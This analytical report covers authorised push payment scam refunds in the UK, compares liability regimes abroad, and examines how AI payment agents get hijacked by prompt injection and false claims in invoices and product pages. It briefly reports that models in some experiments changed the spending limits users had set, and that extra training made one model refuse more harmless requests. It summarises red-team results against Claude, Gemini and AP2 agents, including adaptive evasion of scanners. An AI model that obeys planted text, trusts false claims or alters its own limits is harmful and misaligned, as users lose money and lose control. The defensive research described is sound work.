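Losses in 2025 were 19% higher than in 2024. In the first half of 2026, losses were up 22% from a year earlier and cases were up 25%. These totals cover more than the scheme does, including larger businesses and payments abroad. They also include each scam in the period when the bank closes the claim, which may be long after the payment.

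Frontier counted scams by the date of payment and found that losses were about £73 million a year lower after the scheme began than in 2023. Losses per £1 million of transfers fell from £181 to £116. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, though it rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly because of low-value scams.

The date matters most for investment scams, because victims may believe for months that their money is growing. Data from Refundee, a firm that represents victims, suggests that reporting can take 18 months on average. Many of the investment scams in the 2025 totals therefore probably began before the scheme did. To make the periods comparable, Frontier's main estimate includes only scams that victims reported within six months, both before and after the change.

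UK Finance (2026) objected that this method under-counts investment and romance scams, which it says are growing quickly. The under-count applies to both periods, so it does not by itself produce a false fall. But the under-count would mislead if criminals had moved from quick scams to slow ones, and Frontier accepts that it can't yet measure the trend in investment scams.

Leaving out investment scams narrows the gap between UK Finance's figures and Frontier's estimate but doesn't close it. The remaining losses in UK Finance's figures were £352 million in 2023 and £355 million in 2025. Over that period, losses from scams on personal customers' payments abroad, which the scheme doesn't cover, grew by an estimated £39 million. Subtracting all of that growth from the 2025 figure gives a fall of about a tenth, roughly half of Frontier's estimate. This rough calculation could understate the improvement,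 because some of the claims that banks closed in 2025 concerned older scams.

Late reporting is less likely to explain the latest figures. About 69% of cases in the first half of 2026 were purchase scams, in which someone pays for goods that never arrive, and most buyers notice that fairly soon. So the number of scams probably rose in the scheme's second year, although it might have risen more without the scheme.

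### How much did the refund rule contribute?

The scheme applied to every bank at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier instead compared firms with one another. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming scam money cut those rates by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some made no cut.

Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, because a firm that has an unusually bad nine months will often do better afterwards. But the worst firms had received 25 to 40 times as much scam money as the best, relative to their total payments, and bad luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

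Losses were also falling before banks had to refund customers. Regulatory figures reported by Plenitude Consulting show that losses were 18% lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier. The regulator had published its final rules in December 2023, so banks may have been preparing. Frontier reasonably treats those months as a transition period, but this means that much of the measured fall came before the rule took effect.

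Payee checks may also account for some of the fall. Confirmation of Payee compares the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account. The largest banks began introducing it in 2020, and more firms joined in October 2023 and October 2024.

Those checks work much better against some scams than others. Someone who thinks they are paying their usual builder may stop when the bank reports a different name. But a person booking a fake holiday rental doesn't know what name to expect, and the account may well match the name the seller gave. In 2025, losses from fake invoices, impersonation and criminals posing as company bosses fell to record lows, while losses from purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. The £900 invoice is the kind of scam that banks have had the most success against.

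### Who got their money back?

The regulator's figures look much better than UK Finance's. PSR (2026) reports that banks refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost to scams within the scheme, between October 2024 and March 2026. The 88% excludes claims that banks judged ineligible. Frontier measured refunds as a share of all confirmed scam losses on Faster Payments and found that they rose from 54% before the scheme to 65% after it began.

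Refund rates still varied widely between firms, from 48% to 94% at former members of the code and from 21% to 45% at other firms. Firms record claims differently, and some have more customers who send money to cryptocurrency exchanges, but firms also make different choices. Those outside the old code deducted an excess in 93% of cases, compared with 53% for its members.

Total spending on refunds hardly changed, because banks refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. But one firm's yearly refund bill rose by £18 million, and another's fell by £14 million. For one firm, the increase was 2.6% of its revenue, which could matter to a small company trying to grow.

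### Careless customers and false claims

Banks had feared that customers would take less care once they expected a refund. The regulator found no sign of this, noting that banks rejected only about 3% of claims for lack of care. But that figure mostly reflects how often banks could prove gross negligence. Several banks told Frontier that the exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims on this ground and others rejected none, which suggests that the variation comes more from the firms' policies than from their customers' behavior.

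A better reason to doubt that carelessness grew much is that few people knew the scheme protected them. In a January 2025 survey, 24% of consumers were aware of it, and only about half of scam victims asked for a refund. This reason will weaken as awareness spreads. Carelessness would probably appear first in small purchase scams, which have risen recently.

Confirmed false claims were also rare, at 0.2% of claims and 0.5% of their value. A few firms suspected that the true number had risen but lacked the evidence to reject the claims. The figures therefore rule out a large number of obviously false claims, but they could miss a smaller number of convincing ones.

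### Honest payments and displaced fraud

A bank that holds suspicious payments will also hold some honest ones. Frontier found that banks delayed and questioned more payments, mainly risky ones such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges or abroad. Use of Faster Payments kept growing, so the inconvenience did not drive many people away. But nobody seems to have counted how many honest payments banks blocked or measured how much harm the delays caused.

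Some fraud moved to payments the scheme does not cover. Estimated losses on personal customers' payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although they had been growing since early 2023. Which? (2026), the consumer group, also reports a sharp rise in scams using transfers within the same bank, which the scheme excludes.

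These side effects are large enough to change the scheme's overall balance of costs and benefits. The table combines Frontier's yearly estimates with the regulator's forecast of the cost of delays, which Frontier did not include in its total.

| Yearly effect | Benefit or cost |
|---|---|
| Fall in scams that victims reported within six months | £73m benefit |
| Similar fall in slower scams, if it occurred | £18m benefit |
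| Extra spending by payment firms on prevention and administration | £44m–£56m cost |
| Growth in scams on payments abroad, if the scheme caused all of it | £39m cost |
| Delays and inconvenience for customers | £6m–£25m cost |

The table leaves out refunds because they move a loss from one party to another without changing its size. The first and third rows alone give a net gain of £17 million to £29 million. Adding the slower scams and the payments abroad changes the result to between a net loss of £4 million and a net gain of £8 million. Including delays as well lowers it to between a net loss of £29 million and a net gain of £2 million.

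Frontier thinks the true result is positive, because scams would probably have grown without the scheme and because the estimates leave out victims' distress. That is plausible, but it makes the case for the scheme depend partly on fairness to victims and on fraud that the scheme is assumed to have prevented.

### Where customers still bear most of the loss

In June 2026, Seers reported for Reuters that Britain was still the only country to make these refunds compulsory. In the rest of Europe, customers bear far more of the losses. A December 2025 joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that customers bore about 85% of losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, mainly because criminals had tricked them into paying. British victims of authorised push payment fraud bore 39% of their losses in 2025. The European figure also includes unauthorised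 transfers, so the real difference is probably larger.

The American dispute over Zelle, which several large banks own, is also about consent. Regulation E's refund rules apply if a thief makes the transfer, but not if a customer is tricked into making it. In 2023 Zelle began requiring its member banks to refund some victims of impostors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Zelle's operator and three of its owners in December 2024, alleging that customers of those banks had lost more than $870 million since 2017. The bureau dropped the case in March 2025, after a change of administration. New York's attorney general sued the operator that August.

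When refunds depend on consent, a bank has a financial reason to decide that the customer gave it. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that the three banks refunded 38% of the Zelle payments that customers disputed as unauthorised in 2023, down from 62% in 2019. The fall does not prove that the banks misclassified claims, because customers may have made weaker ones. The British scheme reduces this problem because a consumer can usually get a refund whether or not the bank classifies the payment as authorised.

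### Making telecoms companies and online platforms pay

British banks complain that they pay for scams that begin elsewhere. UK Finance traced 66% of cases in 2025 to online sources and 17% to calls or texts. Online scams tend to be small, so they accounted for only 32% of losses. The figures depend on victims knowing where a scam began, and the banks would gain if technology companies helped pay for refunds. But platforms seem able to do more to stop scams. In a trial with one major platform, intelligence from the banks helped it detect 30% more fraudulent adverts.

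Three governments or groups of governments have gone further than Britain, each in a different way.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework has applied since December 2024. The bank bears the whole loss if it failed a listed duty, such as sending instant payment alerts, imposing a 12-hour wait after someone sets up a new security token, or providing a way to freeze an account at any hour. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company failed one of its own, such as filtering out texts that contain known malicious links, the telecoms company bears the loss. If neither failed, the customer bears it.

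This framework is close to the conditional rules in the invoice example, and its duties are fairly easy to check. A bank that fails in its duties can't dilute its liability by sharing it. However, a company that has met every duty has little financial reason to do more. The framework also covers only phishing, where the criminal makes the payment, so victims who are persuaded to send the money themselves get nothing from it. Social media companies and messaging apps have no duties under it.

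Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, covers more than banks. It requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines of up to about A$50 million. The government chose banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms, including social media, as the first industries to cover. Victims can seek compensation from any company that failed in its duties, and more than one may have to contribute. The duties apply to an industry only after the government formally designates it. In November 2025 the Treasury proposed designating the first industries from July 2026, with detailed codes to follow.

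A requirement to take "reasonable steps" can adapt as criminals change their methods, unlike Singapore's list. But a victim may have to show what went wrong inside a company they have never dealt with. American businesses had a similar problem when they disputed whether their bank's security was commercially reasonable.

Under the EU's Payment Services Regulation, victims will still claim from their bank. The European Parliament and member states agreed in November 2025 that a bank must refund a customer who was tricked by a criminal posing as that bank, provided that the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. The bank can then recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Companies advertising financial services on very large platforms will also have to show that they have permission to sell them. These rules will apply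 only after a transition period, so they had not affected any refunds by December 2026.

A platform that pays only for scams it knows about has a strong reason to act on reports but less reason to look for scams itself. That may be why regulators are also using other powers. PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026) reports that the European Commission has accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts.

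Britain may still follow. Simmons & Simmons' *Payments View* (2026) reports that the regulator planned to publish data in December 2026 on the platforms scammers use most, and to consult on changes to the refund scheme, with a decision due in May 2027. The government intends to merge the regulator into the Financial Conduct Authority, but *A Streamlined Approach to Payment Systems Regulation* (2026) confirms that the refund rules will carry over.

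None of these laws has yet produced good evidence on whether liability makes a technology company prevent more fraud. The closest evidence comes from the British banks where scammers held accounts. Like platforms, these banks had played a part in scams without having to refund victims, and they tightened their controls once they became liable for half of each refund. But a bank can see stolen money arrive and can freeze it. A social media company sees an advert and often never learns whether anyone paid, so it would learn little from having to pay refunds unless banks also told it which adverts had led to losses. The deployer in the £900 invoice example is better placed than either, because it could see both the deception and the payment.

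## Which parties can stop an agent from being hijacked, and how well?

No company or user can yet stop every hijack. The best AI models resist almost all the attacks in published tests, but many others often fail. Some of the strongest protection comes from ordinary software that limits what a deceived agent can do.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry group of AI companies, distinguishes two kinds of control. Probabilistic controls, such as a better-trained model, make an attack less likely to work. Deterministic controls, such as code that blocks payments to anyone not on an approved list, work the same way whatever the agent has read. After an attack, an outsider can usually check whether a company had such a list, but would find it much harder to judge whether its model was resistant enough.

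### Model providers: training and classifiers

Model providers train their models to give text in a web page or an invoice less authority than instructions from the deployer or the user. They can also run classifiers, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity for signs of an attack.

Testers measure these defences by the share of attacks that succeed, and that share depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. A payment fraudster may get many, since sending another invoice costs almost nothing.

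VentureBeat reports figures from the system card (a safety report published with a new model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts to hijack the model failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers with 200 attempts usually succeeded. They would almost always have succeeded if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, so some test scenarios were evidently much harder to break than others.

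Later models did far better. The table adds results from Anthropic's later system cards, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and Digital Applied (2026). Gray Swan is an outside security firm.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
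| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, against attackers who adapt | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

Only rows from the same test are comparable. The Fable 5 figure may be the share of all attempts that succeeded, in which case the share of scenarios that attackers eventually broke would be higher.

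In another test, no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. That is an excellent result, but it doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If attacks worked 2% of the time, a test of 129 independent cases would still have about a 7% chance of finding no successful attacks. Anthropic also tested its own product and chose the attacks itself. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later system card, reports that resistance to planted instructions improved again.

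Other companies' models have often done much worse. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card whose figures are not entirely consistent, describes a benchmark of 14 models. After 100 attempts, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 75.6% of the time against the weakest Gemini model.

Training a model to ignore planted instructions may not help when the planted text is a false claim instead. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) gave shopping agents product pages with a false claim, for example that the cheaper of two suitable products had been discontinued. Across 17 Google models, the agent recommended the more expensive product in 23% to 73% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 41%, and Claude Opus 5 in only 1.2%. Opus 5 typically checked with the merchant, suggested something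 else or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand, so a model can learn to treat such claims as needing verification.

Training may also make a model too cautious. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in coding tests more reliably than the previous version, but also refused more harmless ones. Those tests concerned malicious users rather than planted text, but an accounting agent would be of little use if it distrusted everything in an invoice.

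An outsider can rerun a test after a theft if the deployer recorded which version of the model it used and the provider still offers that version. Classifiers are harder to check because a provider can change them without changing the model's name.

### Deployers: separation, permissions and confirmations

A deployer can keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. CaMeL is the best-known design that does this. As the Frontier Model Forum describes it, CaMeL turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads any outside material. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about how the program may use it.

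In the £900 invoice example, the owner asks the agent to pay this month's bills. The program might read each invoice, find the supplier's name and the amount, look up the supplier's account in the company's records, and pay. A second model, which can't pay anyone, does the reading and returns only the name and the amount. The hidden text can't add a step to the program, and it can't supply a new account number if the rules require account numbers to come from the company's records.

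This would stop the theft, but only because of that last rule. If a deployer let invoices update bank details to save its clients trouble, the theft would be possible again. Hidden text could still mislead the second model about the amount. When a real supplier changes banks, the owner has to update the record by hand. According to Louck and colleagues, CaMeL also lowers an agent's score on ordinary tasks by several percentage points. If the deployer had kept the program, the rules and the origin of each value, an investigator could inspect them afterwards.

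Limiting permissions is simpler. The Forum warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An invoice agent needs some of each, since it reads the company's accounts, opens emails from strangers and sends money. The deployer can still limit each one, for instance by letting the agent pay only known suppliers.

Filters that scan incoming text are easier to add, but weaker. In a deliberately varied test, a filter built by Louck and colleagues wrongly flagged 12% of harmless material. At that rate, a filter scanning the 10,000 invoices in the earlier example would hold up about 1,200 legitimate ones to catch at most ten hijacks. Two other AI models that could see the filter's verdict and reword their attacks evaded it with 79% of instructions to alter a purchase and 17% of instructions to fetch someone else's payment details.

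A second AI model can instead check whether each action fits the user's request. One such system costs about one dollar per thousand requests, according to Louck and colleagues, while another adds seconds of delay. At that price, running ten checks on each of 10,000 invoices would cost about $100. For a deployer, the engineering work and false alarms probably matter more than the computing bill.

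Asking the user to confirm a payment works only if the user checks the details. The Forum warns that people may click through confirmation requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. Louck and colleagues tested a rule under which the agent asks the user before choosing a more expensive product than the user's request seemed to need. The agent asked about all 68 manipulated purchases. It also asked about all 16 honest requests for a better product where the user had set no budget, but none of the 8 where the user had set one. No people answered the questions in the test, so it can't show how many thefts the questions would have prevented.

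Logs alone don't stop an attack, but they can help a deployer notice one that targets many clients. They use storage and can expose private information. An outsider can rely on them more if someone besides the deployer holds a copy.

### Users: payee lists and spending limits

Louck and colleagues also tested the kind of list and limit that a user can set. They applied two checks from Google's payment protocol to purchases made with 27 models and corrupted by merchant text. A list of allowed payees blocked all 634 payments that the text had redirected to an attacker. A limit set at the displayed price blocked all 534 purchases with an inflated price, but it allowed all 597 purchases that included an unwanted extra without changing the total.

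The limit in that test was very tight, but the £1,000 limit in the invoice example would let the £900 payment through. A list of approved payees would stop it, but someone would have to approve each new supplier and each change of account.

These limits are reliable only if the agent can't change them, and in the Cornell Tech and Yale experiments most models changed them. A bank or wallet that enforces the limits in its own code protects users much better and has a record of when the user set them.

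Users can also choose a safer agent, but they have little information to guide them, and few small businesses will compare attack success rates before buying accounting software. In another test by Louck and colleagues, one Google model leaked another customer's payment details in 5% of attacks and a different Google model did so in 95%, so choosing a familiar brand is not enough. Price was not a reliable guide in the test either.

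### Banks, card networks and merchants

Card networks can restrict how an agent uses the stand-in card number, or token, it receives. Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained* describes tokens that work only for one agent, with limits for each session and each merchant. A thief who steals such a token can do little with it, but these restrictions don't stop a hijacked agent from buying something within its limits.

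A bank's check of the payee's name could be more reliable with an agent than with a person, if the deployer's code stops the payment whenever the names don't match. Anomaly detection is harder, because a £900 payment to a new account could be a legitimate first payment to a supplier. None of the security tests described here measured how often a bank's monitoring catches a hijacked agent. Banks can produce records of their checks and delays, but the parties can still dispute whether the detection was good enough, as they did in the American lawsuits over business accounts.

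Merchants need to tell a customer's shopping agent from a malicious bot. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard Agent Pay both use digital signatures to do this. *Securing agentic commerce*, which Lohe and Allen wrote for Cloudflare, explains the method. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, worked on the method with both networks.

An agent's developer keeps a private key secret and registers with the network, which publishes the matching public key in a directory. When the agent visits a merchant's website, it signs its request with the private key. The signature covers the web address, a start and expiry time, a single-use number, and a label showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. The merchant, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, looks up the public key, checks the signature, and rejects requests that have expired or that reuse a number.

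The merchant then knows that the request is authentic, unaltered and from an approved agent, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. This takes merchants little work. A Visa representative calls it "no-code functionality" in VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, though merchants may need to do some integration. The protocol helps against impostors but not against hijacked agents, which still have their keys and sign requests as usual.

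In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, announced Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google. It links the cardholder's identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting purchase in a tamper-resistant record that merchants and issuers can check. Fourez presents it mainly as a way to settle disputes, although merchants can also use it to decide whether to ask for further confirmation. The record should make it harder to falsely deny authorising a purchase. It can prevent a hijack only if the instructions are specific enough for someone to notice that the purchase doesn't match them.

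### How Google's Agent Payments Protocol works

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also records what the user allowed in signed statements called mandates, and other parties can use ordinary code to check each payment against them. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may make the purchase, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways for a user to authorize a purchase. If the user is present, they see and approve the final purchase on a trusted screen that no language model controls. If the user is away, they first sign open mandates that set limits, such as a maximum amount or a list of allowed payees. The agent later fills in the details and signs closed mandates with its own key.

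Suppose the £900 invoice went through a system like this, with the invoice in place of a shop's checkout.

1. The owner signs an open mandate that lets this agent, identified by its public key, pay invoices of up to £1,000.
2. The criminal, posing as the supplier, signs a payment request for £900 with his own bank details.
3. The deceived agent signs a closed mandate for that request. The mandate contains a hash of the request, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the amount or the account.
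4. The company that releases the payment checks the signatures, the hash and the £1,000 limit. Everything matches, and the criminal gets the money.

The signatures prove that the owner set this limit, that the agent's key approved this payment, and that nobody altered the details afterwards. They don't prove that the business owed anyone £900, or that the account belonged to its supplier. The agent was deceived before it signed, so its valid signature approved a payment to the account the criminal chose. If the owner had added a list of allowed payees to the open mandate, the payment would have failed at step 4.

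AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The limits in the mandate are supposed to cap the damage. But Louck and colleagues found that Google's sample agent for purchases with the user present left those limits empty, though the sample for purchases with the user absent included a payee list and an amount range.

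### What happened when researchers attacked AP2

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi and colleagues, 2026) reports the first published attacks of this kind on AP2. Planted text could change which product an agent preferred and make it reveal another user's data. The tests ran one shopping task ten times on one model, so they show that the attacks are possible but give little idea of how often they succeed.

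Louck and colleagues ran many more tests on Google's unmodified sample code, using the cheap Gemini models intended for it. Planted instructions made the agent fetch another user's payment details in 90% of tests and corrupted the signed purchase in 56%. The false factual claims worked in 73% of tests on a newer model in the same line. The first two rates rose from 32% and 14% as the researchers improved the wording over three rounds against the same model. A defence that stops one fixed set of attacks may therefore fail against a criminal who keeps improving them.

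The researchers' proposed defence stops the agent from choosing whose payment details to request, and compares each signed purchase with what the merchant displayed. In their tests, it blocked the attacks that stole payment details or altered the purchase, without rejecting any honest purchases. But it accepted all 68 purchases in which a false claim had led the agent to a more expensive product, because the product and price matched what the merchant displayed. Google acknowledged the leak of payment details as a moderate-severity bug and was working on a fix.

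They also tried the false claims on Google's own consumer assistant. The assistant rejected the strongest claim in all eight trials when the user pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all twelve trials when it came from a web page. The page without the claim never changed the recommendation. The samples are small, but a defence that works only on text the user enters would not protect an agent that reads other people's invoices.

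In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) examined the whole design of AP2's second version and listed 48 threats, eight of which they rated high-risk. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and showed that all eight could be carried out on it. Their ratings depend partly on judgement, and their tests don't show how common such attacks would be.

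In one demonstration, a user asked for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claimed in its terms that the agent might need authority to spend up to $80. The agent's internal check should have flagged this, but an earlier change to its instructions had weakened it. The user saw the higher limit, which was described as headroom for the checkout, and approved it. The merchant then charged $80, and every signature was valid.

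The attack needed the weakened check, a dishonest merchant and a user who accepted the explanation. Ordinary code that rejected any limit above the user's original $50 would have prevented it. In a dispute, though, the signed $80 mandate would look like good evidence against the user, much as a correct PIN did in the British card cases.

Aviv and colleagues also found gaps in what AP2's records can prove. A marketplace may sign as the seller, hiding which shop set the price. Some companies may leave no proof that they carried out their checks, and privacy rules may require them to delete evidence. The information payment companies use to judge a payment's risk can also be unsigned, so an attacker could alter it. The protocol leaves others to decide how long to keep the records and how to retrieve them in a dispute.

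### How much loss would remain?

No published test measures how much money a well-protected set of real agents would still lose, but a rough calculation can show how the defences might combine. Suppose a criminal sends up to 15 different £900 invoices to each of 10,000 businesses, whose agents all run on a model with Opus 5's 2.0% rate. If each deceived agent tries to pay once, about 200 agents would try to pay a total of £180,000.

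If 95% of the businesses allow payments only to accounts already on file, and the bank enforces this, about ten payments would go through, costing £9,000. Real invoices may be easier or harder to resist than Gray Swan's attacks, and businesses without payee lists may also have weaker agents, so the true figure could be quite different.

A list of approved payees doesn't stop a listed supplier from overcharging, and a spending limit that allows ordinary purchases also allows a more expensive product that the agent chose because of a lie. Businesses will also keep adding suppliers to the list, and some will be fake. Tighter rules would catch more of these cases, but the owner would have to approve so many payments that the agent would save little work.

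The table brings together the main defences. "Easy to verify" assumes that the party kept dated records.

| Party | Defence | Main cost | Measured effect | Could an outsider verify it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training against planted instructions | Research; possibly more refusals of honest requests | 2.0% of attacks succeed within 15 attempts on Opus 5; far more on many other models | Partly, by testing the same version again |
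| Model provider | Added safeguards such as classifiers | Computing; false alarms | Cut success within 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1% | Difficult |
| Deployer | Separating instructions from data (CaMeL) | Engineering; a lower score on ordinary tasks | Blocks actions its rules forbid; false amounts can still get through | Easy, from the code and rules |
| Deployer | Scanning incoming text | 12% false alarms in a demanding test | Adaptive attackers evaded one scanner with 17% to 79% of instructions | Presence easy, quality difficult |
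| Deployer | Asking for confirmation | User's time and attention | Questioned 68 of 68 manipulated purchases; users' answers untested | Easy, but not whether the user read it |
| Deployer | Logs | Storage; privacy | Help detection and disputes; no direct prevention | Easy if someone else holds a copy |
| User | List of approved payees | Approving each new payee | Blocked 634 of 634 redirected payments | Easy |
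| User | Spending limit | Blocks some honest payments | Blocked 534 of 534 inflated prices when set at the displayed price | Easy |
| Bank | Payee checks and anomaly detection | Delays to honest payments | No measured rate for hijacked agents | Checks easy, quality of detection difficult |
| Card network | Single-use or restricted credentials | Changes to payment systems | Limit the use of stolen details; no published rate | Easy |
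| Network and merchant | Agent registration and signatures | Small for merchants | Identify the agent; do not detect that someone has deceived it | Easy |

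## Who pays for a hijacked agent's payment under present law?

The United States, Britain and the European Union have no law in force written for purchases by AI agents, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that helps merchants fight chargebacks. Banks and courts must apply rules that assume a person makes each payment. No published court decision appears to have applied these rules to a hijacked agent, so the answers depend on the rules' wording and how lawyers interpret it.

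They also depend on who the customer is. The owner in the £900 invoice example has a business account, and consumers often have stronger rights. Suppose an American homeowner lets an agent pay her household bills from her bank account. A criminal emails her a fake $900 plumber's bill with hidden instructions, and the agent pays him.

### American consumers: who initiated the transfer?

Regulation E limits a consumer's loss only if the transfer was unauthorised. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* treats a transfer as unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

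An exception applies when a customer gives someone else an "access device", meaning a card, a code or any other means of getting into the account. Until the customer tells the bank to stop that person's transfers, they do not count as unauthorised and the customer is fully liable for them. The official comment on the rule gives the example of a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer allowed.

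If this exception applies to agents, notifying her bank protects the homeowner only from later payments. Suppose the agent sends the criminal $900 on Monday, she tells her bank on Tuesday to stop accepting the agent's payments, and the agent sends another $900 on Wednesday. She loses Monday's $900 but not Wednesday's. If the exception doesn't apply, prompt reporting limits her total loss to $50.

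Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which leaves out software. A program is therefore not a "person" to whom the homeowner could have given an access device, which seems to help her. But a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the homeowner initiated it. She has to show that some other person did, and the result depends on who that was.

| Who initiated the $900 transfer? | Effect under Regulation E | Who bears the loss |
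|---|---|---|
| The homeowner, using the agent as a tool | Not unauthorised, because no other person initiated it | Homeowner |
| The deployer, which she allowed into her account | Probably within the exception, because a company is a person | Homeowner, until she tells the bank to stop |
| The criminal, by planting the instructions | Unauthorised | Bank, apart from up to $50 if she reports it promptly |
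| The agent itself | Neither the definition nor the exception clearly fits | Unclear, but probably the homeowner |

Other American law gives some support to treating the agent as a tool. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, notes that most states have adopted a law under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The usual legal definition of an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, and participants at a symposium the association held in autumn 2025 disagreed about whether that definition can cover software.

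### Is a hijack more like hacking or like a scam?

The homeowner's best argument is that the criminal initiated the transfer. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* give two examples of transfers that are unauthorised even though the customer willingly gave account details to a merchant or wallet company. In one, a criminal hacks the merchant's computers and uses the details. In the other, a criminal hacks into the customer's phone and pays himself from the mobile wallet on it. The wallet example is close to a hijack, because the criminal uses payment software that the customer set up.

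A bank could reply that nobody broke into the homeowner's agent. The criminal sent an email, and the agent used its valid access to pay a bill, which was the task she had given it. If the homeowner had instead given her login to her son and the fake bill had fooled him, she would bear the loss because he had permission to pay bills.

The comparison with the son fits better when an agent accepts a false claim in an invoice, since a person might make the same mistake. It fits less well when an agent follows an instruction hidden in white text, because the agent is then behaving more like a hacked computer. A court could reasonably treat the two cases differently, but a criminal can put both attacks in one email, and there may then be no way to tell which one worked.

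The exception also makes more sense for relatives than for software. A customer who lends her son a card can judge how careful he is and can take the card back, but she has no practical way to judge how well a language model resists hidden text.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this is settled. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's note, calls the dispute between customer and bank "largely settled". The firm thinks customers usually have to bear the cost of payments by any person or program they trusted with their login details. But the note is mainly about agents that go beyond their instructions and doesn't discuss hijacks. The Consumer Bankers Association asks what happens if a criminal compromises an agent, but doesn't answer. Baird Holm's *Shoppers Paradise or Nightmare*, from another law firm, finds "a mass of unanswered questions" about payments that exceed the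 user's limits. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns banks that they may end up paying for agents' errors.

The homeowner therefore has a good case if the criminal planted instructions, and a weaker one if he only lied. But the FAQs are guidance that a court need not follow, and a bank has enough legal support to refuse her claim. She will probably bear the loss at first and have to fight to recover it.

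Lande adds that the customer must have received no benefit from the payment. The homeowner received none, since she still owes her real plumber. This is harder to show for a user whose agent fell for a false claim and bought an unnecessarily expensive camera, because the user has the camera. Lande also notes that Regulation E requires banks to correct an "incorrect" transfer. The homeowner might argue that money meant for her plumber went to the wrong account, but the bank sent it where the agent told it to.

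A customer would be better off if the bank had supplied the agent. Under the official comments, customers are not liable for erroneous or fraudulent transfers that a bank's employee initiates. Software is not an employee, but a bank would struggle to argue that a customer who used the bank's assistant had given an outsider access to the account.

Some companies that deploy agents may also owe refunds. Regulation E treats a company as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers, even if it holds no deposits. The Bureau gives the example of a payment company whose mobile wallet draws on the customer's account at a separate bank. A deployer that offers a similar wallet could have the same duty to investigate errors, while one that only sends instructions through someone else's wallet might not.

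### What the bank has to prove

The bank must prove that the homeowner authorised the transfer. It must investigate promptly and reasonably, without waiting for her to send more information or contact the payee. Her carelessness doesn't matter, so the bank can't refuse a refund on the ground that she never set up a list of approved payees.

Banks may find it hard to tell whether a customer allowed a shopping agent's payment. A bank may see what the agent spent, but the deployer usually holds the record of what the customer asked for. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports on a banking conference where speakers discussed this problem.

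If the access-device exception applies, the bank only has to show that the homeowner connected the agent to her account and had not withdrawn its access. It would not need to know what she told the agent or whether a criminal had hijacked it. If banks could not rely on the exception, they would have a strong reason to demand better records from deployers.

### Can a bank's terms put the loss on the customer?

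Some banks have tried to settle by contract who pays. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports one such contract change in November.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars any agreement between a consumer and "any other person" from waiving a right that the Act gives the consumer. This applies to a deployer's terms as well as a bank's. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* confirms that an agreement can't make a customer pay more for unauthorised transfers than Regulation E allows. The Bureau takes the view that card-network rules can't reduce consumers' legal protections either.

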